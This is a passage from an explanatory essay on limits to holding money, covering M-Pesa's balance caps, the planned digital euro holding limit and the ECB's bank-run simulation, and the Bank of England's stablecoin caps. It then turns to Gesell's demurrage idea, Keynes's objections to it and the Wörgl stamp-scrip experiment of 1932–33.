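The 2014 regulations make it fairly hard to get around the cap by using several SIM cards in one's own name. Providers must record and independently check each customer's identity card or passport number and make sure the SIM card is registered. But a customer can also have accounts with competing providers. Airtel Money raised its cap to 500,000 shillings at the same time as M-Pesa, so someone who uses both can apparently hold 1 million. People could also borrow a relative's account, as Chinese savers did with the currency quota. There seems to be no estimate of how many Kenyans do either.

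Business Daily's *Safaricom triples daily M-Pesa limits to Sh500,000* describes the best-known allegation about multiple accounts. A suspect in the 2019 terrorist attack on the DusitD2 hotel in Nairobi had allegedly registered several accounts beforehand and received huge sums from South Africa. Safaricom told the court that it had already flagged him. If that is right, its monitoring detected activity that the caps had not prevented. The case is weak evidence about ordinary customers, who have less reason to open several accounts.

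Splitting a payment is much easier, and Safaricom openly allowed it. When it kept the limit of 150,000 shillings per payment in August 2023, it told customers they could make as many payments as they liked up to the daily limit. Many Kenyans already knew the method. *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* (2023) found that users broke payments into smaller ones to avoid fees, and that some divided large transactions between agents so that no single agent knew the full amount.

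### When businesses depend on the system

The central bank acknowledged in its 2023 press release that the size of the wallet had constrained businesses. According to Safaricom's figures, more than 606,000 businesses received 1.625 trillion shillings through its merchant service in the year to March 2023, an average of roughly 7,300 shillings a day each. If an average business left all its takings in the account, it would reach a cap of 100,000 shillings in two weeks and one of 300,000 in about six. A business ten times that size would reach the lower cap on the second day and the higher one on the fifth.

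Such a business has to keep emptying its account, usually into a bank, or turn customers away. A low cap on businesses can therefore push more money out through the gateways, because owners have to withdraw takings they might have spent inside the system. The same cap makes almost no difference to households that receive a few thousand shillings and soon spend them.

This helps to explain why M-Pesa's cap kept rising. The cap suited a service for sending small sums home, but it became a problem once shops, schools and the government were collecting money through the same accounts. These organisations had far more influence than a few savers with full wallets, and the central bank also wanted more people to pay electronically.

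A separate, higher cap for businesses might have relieved the pressure without raising everyone's limit. Safaricom instead gave individuals and businesses the same 500,000-shilling cap. Separate caps would require checking which customers really are businesses, since anyone who wanted to hold more would have a reason to register as one.

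## Can holding limits keep digital money from draining the banks?

Kenya's central bank capped M-Pesa balances mainly to make money laundering harder. European legislators want to cap holdings of the digital euro because they fear that people would otherwise move too much money into it and leave the banks short of funds.

Banks fund their loans partly with customers' deposits. When a customer moves €1,000 from a current account to a digital euro wallet, the bank owes the customer €1,000 less, but it gives up €1,000 of its reserves, the money it keeps at the central bank. The central bank converts those reserves into digital euros, which are a claim on the central bank. The bank still has to fund its mortgages and business loans. If it runs short of reserves, it has to borrow from other banks, investors or the central bank, usually at a higher rate than it paid the depositor. A bank that loses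 many deposits may charge more for loans or make fewer of them.

The danger is greatest when people doubt that their bank is safe. They can already withdraw banknotes, but they have to collect them and find somewhere to keep them. With an uncapped digital euro, they could move their savings to the central bank from their phones at any hour.

### How the digital euro would limit holdings

Each person would have a single holding limit, however many wallets they opened. The Council of the EU's *Single currency Package* (2025), the negotiating position of the member states' governments, lets users divide their limit between providers. With a €3,000 limit, somebody could keep up to €2,000 with a bank and €1,000 with a payment app. A joint wallet's limit is the sum of what its owners assign to it from their own limits, and giving a relative access to a wallet does not raise its limit. People could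 still get around their limit by borrowing an unused wallet from somebody they trust.

A low cap would be a nuisance if it also limited the size of payments. The draft law avoids this by letting money move automatically between the wallet and a linked bank account. Suppose the cap is €3,000 and a user holds €2,800. If a friend repays a loan of €500, the wallet keeps €200 and the remaining €300 goes to the bank account, which planners call the "waterfall". If the user then buys a car for €7,000, €3,000 comes from the wallet and €4,000 from the bank account, through the "reverse waterfall". A user could even keep the wallet empty and pay for anything their bank balance covers.

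Sweeps make a cap much easier to live with, but they work only for online payments, only with the user's permission and only for people who have an ordinary account to link. The Council says nobody should have to open such an account to use digital euros, but a user without one has nowhere to send the excess, so the cap would restrict how much they could receive. If a linked account is temporarily out of service, the money above the cap moves as soon as the account is available again, so a wallet could exceed its cap while the user's bank was down.

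Sweeps send money above the holding limit back to the banks, where the authorities want it. An operator who wants to keep value inside a closed economy would avoid them.

Businesses would face much stricter rules than in Kenya, where they have the same cap as individuals. The Council would let merchants collect digital euros during the day and move them to a bank in a single transfer each evening. Parliament's 24-hour limit for companies would have much the same effect. Most digital euros spent in shops would therefore return to a bank within a day, and few would circulate between companies.

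The Council's text also says that central banks should neither pay nor charge interest on digital euro holdings, which would rule out demurrage. The lack of interest discourages people from saving in digital euros only if banks pay something on deposits. When bank rates are near zero, or when savers care more about safety than interest, limiting the flow of deposits out of banks depends mainly on the cap.

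### What the ECB's simulation found

In October 2025 the ECB gave legislators estimates of how much money would leave the banks under different caps on digital euro holdings. The legislators had chosen the range, up to €3,000 per person. The ECB stressed that the results were illustrative and did not show which limit it favoured. The ECB's *Technical data on the financial stability impact of the digital euro* covers 2,025 banks and compares normal times with a crisis.

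The ECB estimated demand for digital euros in normal times from a survey in which people in every euro country said whether they would hold any, how many, and what they would exchange for them. On average, 66% of respondents were likely to try the currency, and the ECB assumed that nobody else would hold any. Respondents expected to take 77% of the money from bank deposits and most of the rest from cash.

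The ECB then accounted for people keeping more money in bank accounts as they use fewer banknotes, which it expects to add €127 billion to deposits by 2034. At every cap up to €3,000, that inflow would be at least as large as the amount leaving for digital euros in normal times. This comparison makes the digital euro's effect on deposits look a little smaller than it is, because banks would presumably get the €127 billion even without a digital euro.

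But the effect in normal times is small even without this inflow. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the net withdrawals it would face in 30 days of stress. With a cap of €3,000, the ratio for all the banks together would fall from 166% to 163%, still far above the required 100%. Banks' return on equity would fall by 0.09 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the cap. This estimate leaves out any fees that banks would earn from digital euro payments, but also assumes that they would not raise deposit rates to keep customers.

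For its crisis scenario, the ECB assumed that all depositors fill a wallet at once, up to the cap or their total sight deposits (money they can withdraw at any time), whichever is smaller. The banks would lose €156 billion in deposits with a cap of €500 and €699 billion with a cap of €3,000.

The €3,000 cap is six times the €500 cap but lets out only about four and a half times as much money, because many people do not have €3,000 in their current account. The outflow under the €500 cap would fill 312 million wallets, while the outflow under the €3,000 cap would fill only 233 million. A uniform cap therefore gives less protection to banks whose customers have small balances. Under the €3,000 cap, a customer with €2,000 in the bank could take out all of it, while one with €200,000 could take out only 1.5%. In one country, which the ECB does not name, the effect on profits was unusually large,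 mainly because so many depositors there had small balances.

The table sets the crisis results beside the other withdrawals that the ECB cites.

| Case | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Digital euro in a crisis, cap of €500 | 1.8% of retail sight deposits |
| Digital euro in a crisis, cap of €3,000 | 8.2% of retail sight deposits |
| Assumption in the EU's liquidity rules, over 30 days | 5% of retail deposits |
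| Belgium, when the government offered households an attractive savings product | 6.4% of retail deposits |
| Cyprus, banking crisis of 2013 | 20.9% of retail deposits |
| Greece, debt crisis of 2015 | 25.9% of retail deposits |

The first two rows are shares of sight deposits alone, so they would be lower as shares of all retail deposits. Depositors in Cyprus and Greece withdrew far more than this, even without a digital euro to move their money into.

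In the crisis model, banks no longer lend to each other, so they have to use their reserves or borrow from the central bank. With a €3,000 cap, only 13 of the 2,025 banks, with 0.3% of the sector's assets, would fall to the minimum liquidity ratio. Nine of them could drop below it because they would run out of the collateral that the central bank normally accepts. Small lenders and retail banks would be among those that lost the most relative to their size.

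The ECB wants to issue a digital euro, so it has some interest in reassuring results, but some of its assumptions probably make the crisis figures too high. It counted people with accounts at several banks more than once, assumed everyone would open a wallet, and ignored any emergency measures it would take. But it also left out savings and term deposits, which people might use to fill their wallets too.

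A more serious problem is that the depositors most likely to panic have far more than €3,000. More than a third of households' overnight deposits are in accounts of over €100,000, the usual limit of deposit insurance, and companies hold 31% of all overnight deposits. The cap would keep nearly all of this money out of the digital euro, but its owners could still withdraw banknotes or buy stablecoins, most of which are in foreign currencies. The ECB cites this as a reason to issue a digital euro with a cap, since the alternatives would have none. So a cap can keep the digital euro from making a run much worse, but it can't prevent the run.

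### Who would set the cap

Neither the Council nor Parliament has proposed an amount for the holding limit. The €3,000 in the simulation was the highest limit that legislators asked the ECB to test. Legislators have mostly argued about who should set the limit and how easily anyone could change it.

The European Commission's original 2023 proposal gave the ECB broad discretion over the holding limit. Fernando Navarrete Rojas, Parliament's negotiator, wanted much tighter control. The European Parliament's *Digital euro*, a history of the law, describes his November 2025 draft, under which the Commission could lower the limit by itself but would need a new law to raise it. Such a rule would have made it harder to give in to the kind of pressure that kept pushing M-Pesa's cap up.

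EU governments agreed their position on 19 December 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. They would let the ECB set the limits, but only below a ceiling that the Council chooses on the ECB's recommendation. If the Council did not decide within six months, the ECB could use the level it recommended. Each ceiling would last two years, and would continue for another two if the Council did not replace it in time. The ECB would have to publish a technical report on the limits at least 12 months before issuing the first digital euros.

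Parliament would instead give the decision to the Commission, according to the European Parliament's *Establishment of the digital euro* (2026), a summary of the committee's June report. The European Parliament's press release *Digital Euro* adds that members want Parliament to have full decision-making powers in this process. Two political groups challenged the committee's decision to open negotiations, so the whole Parliament voted on 9 July and approved the talks by 416 votes to 169 (European Parliament, *Digital euro*, 2026).

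The cap is also a concession to the banks. In *Digital euro clears key hurdle as EU seeks to break free*, Canepa and Za describe three years of wrangling between the ECB and banks that feared losing deposits and revenue. Laura Casonato of Positive Money Europe, which campaigns for monetary reform, told them that the draft did not present the digital euro as a true alternative to bank deposits. In a statement published by Positive Money, she hoped legislators would raise the cap and eventually remove it, so people could also use digital euros as a store of value. Removing the cap would eliminate the main protection against the outflows in the ECB's crisis scenario.

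By early December 2026 the Council and Parliament had begun negotiating the final law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). Euronews had reported a pledge in Brussels to agree on it by the end of the year. The ECB plans a pilot from the second half of 2027, with staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks as users, and a full launch in 2029. The pilot may show whether sweeps work smoothly, but it is unlikely to show whether holding limits work in a bank run, because its users will be central bank staff.

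### Why the Bank of England dropped personal caps

In June 2026 the Bank of England dropped its personal caps on stablecoins before they took effect. It still feared the effect of stablecoins on lending, because British households and businesses rely on banks for credit much more than those in comparable countries. Issuers also can't deposit the money they receive for their coins back into commercial banks. They must keep at least 30% of it at the Bank of England, where it earns no interest, and can put the rest into short-term government debt.

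The Bank of England's *Sterling-denominated systemic stablecoins* (2026) reports that most respondents thought the planned caps of £20,000 per person and £10 million per business would be very hard to run. To enforce a cap per person, issuers have to know which wallets belong to the same person. Respondents said this would require custom smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), coordination between the companies that handle a coin, or new kinds of digital identity, which would create privacy problems.

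They also doubted that a temporary measure justified such an investment. Some thought £10 million was too low for the uses businesses planned, although the Bank had offered exemptions to larger firms. Another objection was that the caps could push companies to issue stablecoins in other currencies instead. British depositors could then still move money out of their banks, but into coins that were harder for the Bank to control.

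The digital euro should avoid some of these difficulties. The ECB can build the cap into the system before launch, and the draft law requires wallet providers to enforce it. They will still need a way to apply one limit across several providers while protecting users' privacy.

The Bank of England also considered limits on transactions. It rejected them because people could still move large sums out of the banks quickly by making repeated transactions, much as Chinese travellers swiped the same card several times to buy insurance in Hong Kong. Some respondents suggested waiting until a problem appeared to impose any limit. The Bank replied that issuers would need a long time to add caps to systems already in use, and the deposits might be gone by then.

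The Bank chose an aggregate cap of £40 billion for each coin, which it calls a temporary issuance guardrail. To set it, the Bank used the same model as for the personal caps, in which people suddenly move deposits into stablecoins during a severe crisis. It looked at how many banks would fall below the minimum liquidity ratio, how much more banks would borrow from the central bank and how many assets they would have to sell. A £40 billion limit gave roughly the same protection as the personal caps.

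The Bank expects £40 billion to support a volume of payments similar to that of Faster Payments (Britain's instant bank transfers) and the card networks, which it puts at £1.4 to £2.2 billion a day. Each pound would have to change hands only once every 18 to 29 days on average.

The limit applies to each coin separately, so the total can grow with the number of coins. Five coins could together reach £200 billion. The personal caps had the same weakness, since one person could have held £20,000 in each of the five coins.

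### When a capped coin costs more than a pound

An aggregate cap can also push a coin's price above its face value. A stablecoin normally costs about £1 because the issuer sells new coins for £1 and buys them back at the same price. Once the issuer reaches the £40 billion cap, it can't sell any more, and buyers have to buy from existing holders, who can ask for more than £1.

The Bank considers this risk manageable because only a large, sustained flow of money would probably push the price up. That is not very reassuring, since the Bank chose the limit to deal with a large flow of money out of the banks. In a run, a frightened depositor might have to pay £1.03 for a coin that the issuer will redeem for £1. The extra 3p would discourage some people from leaving their bank, which is what the Bank wants. But it would also make the coin less useful for payments, because a shop that accepted it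 at £1.03 could lose money when the panic ended.

The type of cap also affects who can move money out of the banks. A personal cap lets every depositor move a small amount to safety, while under an aggregate cap the coins go to whoever buys first or pays the most, and one large company could take a substantial share.

An issuer that exceeds the £40 billion limit, or expects to, must tell the Bank and submit a plan and timetable for complying again. The Bank intends to loosen the limit and eventually remove it, once it is satisfied that banks have adapted and the risk to lending has passed. It has no similar plan to lift its ban on paying interest to coin holders, although issuers may reward people for spending their coins.

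## How is money that loses value meant to work?

Demurrage is a charge on holding money. Unlike a balance cap, it lets people hold as much as they like, so its effect depends on what they do to avoid the charge. Silvio Gesell, a German merchant who was living in Buenos Aires when a financial crisis struck Argentina in the late 1880s, argued for such a charge in *The Natural Economic Order* (1916). He mainly wanted to abolish interest and did not object to people saving.

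Gesell started from the fact that money keeps better than goods. A farmer has to sell potatoes before they rot, and even iron rusts and takes up space. Somebody with gold or banknotes can lock them in a safe and wait at almost no cost. Merchants therefore buy only when they can resell at a profit that covers interest on their money. Gesell called this return "basic interest" and put it at 4% to 5% a year. If merchants demanded much more, people would barter, produce more for themselves or pay with bills of exchange (written promises to pay later).

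In Gesell's parable, a shipwrecked stranger asks Robinson Crusoe for a loan of provisions and tools but refuses to pay interest. Crusoe agrees because the stranger will return new goods later, while rats, moths and rust would damage the goods he keeps in storage. A moneylender could have refused the loan and kept his money in a safe, where it would not decay.

Gesell thought basic interest also held back investment. Nobody will build a house that returns 3% a year if merchants will pay 5% to borrow the same money, so building stops while houses are still scarce and rents are still high. If money lost its advantage over goods, people would keep building until rents and interest rates in general fell.

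### The stamped note

Gesell proposed a $100 note with 52 dated spaces. Every Wednesday, whoever held the note would have to attach a ten-cent stamp to keep it at face value. Anyone who spent the note on Tuesday would leave that week's stamp to somebody else. Over a year the stamps would cost $5.20, or 5.2% of the note's face value, less than half the 1% a month typical of stamp scrip in the 1930s. At the end of the year, the holder would exchange the full note for a new one.

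A state currency office would keep prices stable by issuing notes when prices fell and withdrawing some when they rose. It could shrink the money supply by about 5% a year just by not spending its income from stamps, and the charge would then also be a sink.

A charge this low would still allow large hoards, but Gesell expected them to disappear because people would rather spend or lend their notes than pay the charge. He illustrated the results with imaginary citizens. A shopkeeper describes a customer who hesitated for an hour over a sewing machine, then bought it when reminded that his notes would soon need stamps. A bank cashier reports that money circulates three times as fast as before, so less than a third of the old supply is enough. Families store goods long before they need them, using the goods instead of money to hold their savings. Gesell welcomed this because buying goods to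 store, unlike hoarding money, gives producers work.

Another of these citizens still saves at a bank, where the charge does not reduce the deposit. The bank owes the saver the full $100, so it has to lend the notes out quickly or pay for the stamps itself. As deposits grow and fewer businesses need loans, interest falls from 4% to 3%, and the saver expects it to reach zero. Gesell's charge would therefore change how people save without limiting how much they own.

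### The interest floor

Let *i* be the yearly interest on a safe loan and *d* the yearly charge on cash. People will lend spare cash only if the loan returns at least as much as keeping the cash. Ordinary cash returns nothing, so *i* cannot fall below zero, but a charge lowers the return on cash to −*d* and lets *i* fall that far too. If the charge is 5.2%, someone who keeps $100 for a year ends up with $94.80, so they would do better to lend it to a reliable borrower who promises to repay $96.

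In practice, the floor on interest rates is slightly below zero even without a charge on holding money, because storing cash is inconvenient. Goodfriend (2000) notes in *Overcoming the Zero Bound on Interest Rate Policy* that investors accepted slightly negative returns on Japanese government bills in 1998 rather than store large amounts of currency.

Cash can also be worth more than its face value to its holder because it is ready to spend. If this convenience is worth *l* a year, cash with a charge of *d* returns *l* − *d*, and a loan has to match that. Anwar (2026) interprets Gesell's scheme this way in *Begetting Silvio Gesell in the Modern Economy*. If *l* is about 5%, a charge of about 5% removes the advantage of holding money and lets interest fall to zero. Most later proposals are meant to lower interest rates that are already close to zero.

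Inflation has the same effect on cash as a charge. If cash carries a charge of *d* a year and prices rise by *π*, it loses roughly *d* + *π* of its purchasing power each year. Anwar points out that 5% inflation could replace a 5% charge, but money would then be a poor measure of value. Gesell wanted notes to lose value while the dollar stayed stable as the unit for setting prices.

### Keynes's objection

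John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), called Gesell a "strange, unduly neglected prophet" and judged the idea behind stamped money "sound". He agreed that interest on money could stop investment too early. But he thought a charge of 5.2% was too high for the conditions of the time, and that it should roughly equal the gap between the interest rate on money and the return on new investment at full employment. If the interest rate were 4% and the return 2%, the charge should be 2%.

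Keynes also thought Gesell had only "half a theory" of interest. Gesell had explained why interest could not be negative but not why it was positive. Keynes's own explanation was liquidity preference. People want to hold some of their wealth in a form they can spend at once, and they give that up only in return for interest.

Other assets share this advantage, though banknotes have the most of it. Keynes argued that if stamps took it away from banknotes, a long series of substitutes would replace them, including bank money, debts that the lender can call in at any time, foreign money, jewellery and precious metals. The central objection to demurrage is that a charge on one asset encourages people to move their wealth into the next best asset that escapes it.

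Keynes's method of comparing assets makes the objection more precise. An asset's total return is *q* − *c* + *l* + *a*, where *q* is what it yields, *c* is the cost of keeping it, *l* is the value of being able to spend or sell it easily, and *a* is any expected change in its price. The table uses invented figures, in per cent a year, and assumes that nobody expects prices to change.

| Asset | Yield (*q*) | Cost of keeping it (*c*) | Liquidity (*l*) | Total return |
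|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stamped notes | 0 | 5.2 | 5 | −0.2 |
| A new house to let | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Foreign notes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

With ordinary notes, the saver keeps cash and nobody builds the house, but stamping the notes makes the house the better investment, as Gesell predicted. As people build more houses, though, rents fall, and once a new house returns less than 2%, savers prefer foreign notes. Building then stops, well short of the point Gesell hoped to reach. Doubling the charge on stamped notes would make no difference, because foreign notes now set the minimum return a house must offer. That minimum falls by the full amount of the charge only if the charge covers every close substitute or the substitutes are too costly to use.

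### How Gesell and his defenders reply

Gesell had at least a partial answer for much of Keynes's list. Banks would have to pay the charge on any notes they kept and would pass on the cost by paying depositors less interest. Gold would no longer be legal tender, so anyone who insisted on it would have to weigh and test each coin and then find a buyer. People could hoard wine or precious stones, but if many did, prices would rise. The state would own the land. He was weaker on foreign money, mostly hoping that other countries would join an international currency agreement.

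He could also point out that buying jewellery does not take notes out of circulation, because the jeweller receives them and has the same reason to pass them on. This is a good answer to the worry that trade will slow down, but it does not show that interest will fall to zero. The answer also fails if the jeweller starts asking for foreign money instead.

Gesell had a chance to carry out his reform when he became finance commissioner of the Bavarian Soviet Republic in April 1919, but he lasted only a week. According to *Silvio Gesell* (Ilgmann, 2011), Gesell's announcement of a monetary reform led to bank runs, though depositors had other reasons to be nervous of a revolutionary government.

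*Theories of Interest and their relation to the Gesell-Keynes Theory* (Anwar, 2026) gives the most developed modern reply to Keynes. It distinguishes the money people need for payments from the money they keep as savings. People buy wheat to eat even when nobody would store wealth in it, and they could likewise keep stamped notes for a few days to pay for things while saving in other assets. Anwar argues that Keynes overlooked this possibility. An earlier paper from Edinburgh, *From Keynes' Liquidity Preference to Gesell's Basic Interest* (2020), claims that only Gesell's reform solves, in theory, the problem that he and Keynes had both identified.

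Goodfriend cites figures that support the part about payments. Inflation cost holders of American cash about 4% a year on average between 1980 and the late 1990s, and over 10% in the early 1980s. Yet the velocity of the monetary base, which consists of cash and banks' reserves, stayed near 3.3. Evidently a loss of that size did not drive people to pay with something else. But the dollar had the support of law and habit, which a new or private currency would lack.

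Anwar's distinction does not fully answer Keynes's objection, because savers would still compare lending with holding gold or foreign notes, which would limit how far interest rates could fall. It does suggest that a currency could still be useful for payments even if people stopped saving in it. That would be a success for somebody who wants to keep balances small and does not mind where the savings go.

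### From stamps to exchange rates

The American economist Irving Fisher promoted stamp scrip during the Depression as an emergency measure against falling prices, although he rejected Gesell's theory of interest. If prices fall by 10% in a year, the same cash buys about 11% more by the end of the year, so people put off spending and prices fall further. Having to buy regular stamps makes waiting expensive. Ilgmann mentions a short-lived bill in the US Congress to issue $1 billion of stamp scrip and spend it on public works.

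Goodfriend, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, replaced the stamps with what he called a carry tax. The central bank would first charge commercial banks for the electronic reserves they keep with it. Suppose the charge is 3% a year. A bank with spare reserves would rather lend them to another bank at −2% than pay the charge, and competition among lenders would push the rate towards −3%. Banks would then offer similar rates to depositors, and rates on loans and bonds would fall too. (Several central banks have since charged for reserves, though at much lower rates.)

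If the charge applied only to reserves, banks and their customers could avoid it by holding banknotes. Goodfriend thought they would tolerate slightly negative rates for a short time, but would probably hoard cash if they expected rates of −4% or −5% to last a year or more. He therefore proposed putting a magnetic strip in each note to record when it last left a bank. When somebody deposited the note, the bank would deduct the charge for the time since then.

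American notes typically stayed out of the bank for about a week, so a tax of 5% a year would take roughly a tenth of a cent per dollar. The tax on a note kept at home for two years would be about ten cents per dollar, and shops would accept the note only at a discount. The main costs would be more expensive notes and new equipment in banks and cash machines.

Other economists looked for ways to avoid tracking each note. In a 2009 newspaper column, Gregory Mankiw of Harvard described a lottery. The central bank would announce that in a year it would draw a digit from 0 to 9 and cancel every note whose serial number ended in that digit. The expected loss on cash would be 10%, so people would be willing to lend money at, say, −3%. Somebody with a single note would probably lose nothing, but a hoarder with thousands of notes would almost certainly lose close to a tenth of them.

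Ilgmann summarises three methods that Willem Buiter has worked on. One, developed with Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, is a tax on currency like Gesell's. Another is to abolish notes and coins, so that every remaining balance is in a registered account, where deducting a charge is as easy as paying interest. A closed economy with only electronic balances can already collect demurrage this way, but it still has to deal with the substitutes on Keynes's list.

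Buiter's third method is to separate the currency in which people make cash payments from the unit in which they set prices and write contracts. The central bank can then let cash lose value against that unit. Ruchir Agarwal and Miles Kimball have worked out a similar plan, in which electronic money is the unit of account and the central bank sets an exchange rate between it and cash. If the interest rate on electronic money is −4%, the central bank lets the value of cash fall by 4% over the year. Somebody who withdraws $100 in notes and deposits them a year later gets $96 in their account, the same as if the money had stayed there. Nobody has to buy stamps or read magnetic strips, but shops have to decide whether to accept notes at face value.

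Goodfriend had considered a cruder version, in which banks would stop paying out cash whenever the charge on reserves was in force. Cash would then trade at a premium over deposits, as it did for a few months after the banking panic of 1907, and lose that premium over time. He rejected the idea because people who expected a suspension would rush to withdraw cash beforehand. If cash instead starts equal in value to deposits and falls gradually against them, most of the gain from withdrawing early disappears.

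### Whether a charge improves trade

Goodfriend intended his tax to be temporary. A charge on cash does not make cash less attractive than other assets when all interest rates fall together. A permanent charge does make cash less attractive, and people then spend time and effort keeping their balances low. Gesell's charge was permanent, so its benefits would have to outweigh that effort.

Economists' models differ on whether making money lose value increases the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, largely because their assumptions about saving differ. In James Tobin's growth model, as Anwar explains, people save a fixed share of their income, so when money becomes less attractive, more of their savings go into capital and the economy ends up with more of it. In Miguel Sidrauski's model, people choose how much to save, and the return on money has no effect on the amount of capital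 in the long run.

Menner (2011), in *"Gesell Tax" and Efficiency of Monetary Exchange*, reaches a result closer to Gesell's. In the model, either a moderate tax on money or moderate inflation maximises long-run output, investment and welfare. The tax also speeds up recovery from a simulated recession, much as a large government stimulus would. The model treats money as "essential", meaning that people could not make some worthwhile trades without it. That assumption favours the tax, because traders who depend on money cannot all abandon it when it becomes more costly to hold. If they could easily switch to a substitute, as Keynes expected, the tax would presumably achieve less.

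Rulers in much of medieval Europe periodically declared their coins invalid and charged people a fee to exchange them for new ones. *Renovatio Monetae* (Svensson and Westermark, 2020) models this fee as a tax, with the old coins as an illegal substitute for the new. In the model, people pay for new coins if the fee is low, the punishment for using old coins is severe and the ruler leaves a long time between exchanges. An earlier version of the study (2019) gives 25% a year as a common historical rate, almost five times what Gesell proposed.

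## What happened where money that loses value was issued?

The best-known trial of Gesell's idea began in July 1932 in Wörgl, an Austrian town of about 4,300 people. About 350 people were unemployed in the town, and about 1,500 in the town and neighbouring parishes combined. Many residents were behind on their taxes. The town owed 1.3 million schillings to a savings bank in Innsbruck and could not afford to repair its roads.

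The mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, was a follower of Gesell and had watched a similar experiment in Germany. In 1931 a mine owner in the Bavarian village of Schwanenkirchen reopened a coal mine and paid his workers largely in Wära, private notes with a charge of 1% a month. The German government banned the Wära late that year. At most 20,000 Reichsmarks' worth had circulated at any one time, according to *Stamp Scrip* (Fisher, 1933).

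### How the Wörgl notes worked

The town printed 32,000 schillings' worth of "labour certificates" in notes of 1, 5 and 10 schillings. Each note needed a stamp costing 1% of its value at the end of every month. The town paid its employees half, and later three-quarters, of their wages in certificates, and accepted them for taxes, rent and water (September, 2026, *A sustainable miracle?*). Local shops took them too, but the post office and the railway refused them.

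Anyone could also change the certificates into ordinary schillings for a 2% fee, and the scheme's trustees deposited 12,000 schillings at the local Raiffeisen bank as backing.

Far fewer notes circulated than the town had printed. *The Power of Demurrage* (Migchels, 2012) reproduces monthly circulation figures from Alfred Hornung, a critic of the scheme, which average about 5,300 schillings, or roughly 1.2 per resident. Austria's national bank had 153 schillings in circulation per Austrian at the time. Collectors hoarded about another 4,000 schillings' worth of the town's notes as souvenirs.

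Supporters say this small stock of money changed hands extremely often. Fisher repeats the mayor's claim that the sum first paid in wages came back to the town 20 times a month. If those wages were 1,800 schillings, as September reports, the town would have taken in 432,000 schillings a year, well above its total income for 1932. Migchels puts all the trade done with certificates at 2.5 million schillings and concludes that they moved at least a hundred times faster than ordinary money. That total would require every note to change hands more than once a day for 13 months, and Migchels gives no source for it.

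The notes returned to the town quickly, often within days, because people used them to pay taxes. This quick return is poor evidence of fast trade among residents, since a worker who receives a note in the morning and pays overdue tax with it in the afternoon has not bought anything from a shop.

### What the town gained

Wörgl carried out more than 100,000 schillings' worth of public works in 1932. Workers rebuilt and asphalted streets, extended the sewers and began a ski jump, and in 1933 they added a concrete bridge and new street lamps. Visitors were impressed, and prices apparently did not rise.

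The town paid for all this only partly with certificates. *The End Results of the Wörgl Experiment*, a report by the mayor, Unterguggenberger, lists a subsidy of 3.50 schillings per worker per day from an unemployment fund and a provincial grant of 12,000 schillings. Mises Daily's *A Free Money Miracle?*, an essay from an institute that opposes such monetary reform, adds that the Innsbruck bank wrote off 50,000 schillings of overdue interest. The stamps brought in only about 50 schillings a month.

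The rest came largely from back taxes. The parish's total income fell slightly, from 319,731 schillings in 1931 to 315,356 in 1932, and a professor in Innsbruck called the experiment "all bluff". Unterguggenberger replied that the parish's share of federal and provincial taxes had dropped by almost 29,000 schillings, and that the 1931 figure included a single payment of over 76,000. Apart from these two items, the parish's income must have risen by about 101,000 schillings. Residents paid 77,327 schillings of back taxes in 1932, roughly three-quarters of that increase.

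Back taxes can be collected only once. If residents owed 83,000 schillings at the start, as Unterguggenberger says, almost nothing was left to collect. Other accounts put the debt at 118,000, in which case the remainder would have lasted perhaps another year.

It is also unclear how much of this money the certificates brought in. Unterguggenberger's figure covers all of 1932, but the first notes appeared only on 31 July. Fisher reports that the town collected 4,542 schillings of back taxes in the first month or so. At that rate it would have collected about 23,000 by the end of the year, so either payments sped up a great deal or many people had paid before the town issued any certificates. Alex von Muralt, who studied the experiment in 1934, thought only an impartial accountant could confirm the mayor's figures.

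The charge may well have encouraged people to pay their taxes. Someone holding a note about to lose 1% of its value could avoid the loss by settling a tax bill, and some residents paid in advance. September reports that residents used certificates for 90% of the back taxes they paid. But they might have done the same with a note that carried no charge, because the town accepted it and shops elsewhere did not.

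The effect on jobs is even harder to judge. September cites a 25% fall in unemployment in Wörgl during a 19% rise in Austria, but Fisher, who was campaigning for stamp scrip, counted only 30 to 50 permanent new jobs by January 1933. Unterguggenberger points out that spending on unemployment allowances fell by about 15,000 schillings, but some unemployed people no longer qualified because they had been out of work too long.

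Building roads creates jobs whichever currency the workers are paid in. Measuring what the 1% charge added would require a similar town that spent as much on public works but paid for them in ordinary schillings, or in certificates that needed no stamps. Nobody ran that comparison. Wörgl does show that people will accept money that loses value, at least from an employer and tax collector they cannot easily avoid.

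### How much people cashed out

Fisher expected few people to change their notes into schillings, because the 2% fee was twice the price of a monthly stamp. But that comparison only holds for someone who would otherwise keep a note for one month. Two months of stamps cost as much as the fee, so anyone who wanted to save for longer was better off changing the notes into schillings.

People used the gateway heavily. By von Muralt's figures, they had cashed in 34,500 schillings' worth of certificates by the end of March 1933, about seven times the average amount in circulation. Two other sources put the income from the fee for cashing in at 1,326 schillings, which implies a total of 66,300 cashed in. Hornung gives that income as the total for the whole experiment, but a later historian, Wolfgang Broer, cites council minutes showing that the fee had already raised that much by December 1932.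 Even on the lowest of these estimates, holders cashed in nearly the entire stock every month.

Many holders exchanged their certificates before the charge fell due. Broer quotes a municipal secretary who recalled that staff took theirs straight downstairs to the bank on payday. They paid 2% to get money they could save or spend anywhere, even though they could have passed the certificates on without buying a stamp.

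The 12,000 schillings on deposit could not have covered these withdrawals unless somebody kept adding to them. Evidence from September suggests that the town paid in more schillings whenever it reissued the notes. If so, it was indirectly paying part of its wages in ordinary money, with a 2% deduction. The accounts of the daily exchanges, which would settle this, were destroyed in the 1960s.

The Wörgl scheme ended before the town ran out of back taxes to collect. In June 1933 the mayor described it to 170 other Austrian mayors, many of whom wanted to copy it. Austria's central bank, which had the sole right to issue money, then banned the certificates. The town withdrew them on 1 September, and a court in Vienna upheld the ban that November.

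Mises Daily argues that the certificates would soon have failed anyway, because people with no overdue taxes left to pay would have rushed to change their notes into schillings. This is plausible, but the stock of notes was only about 5,300 schillings, against a deposit of 12,000, so a slow drain on the town's budget seems more likely than a bank run.

### Stamp scrip in America

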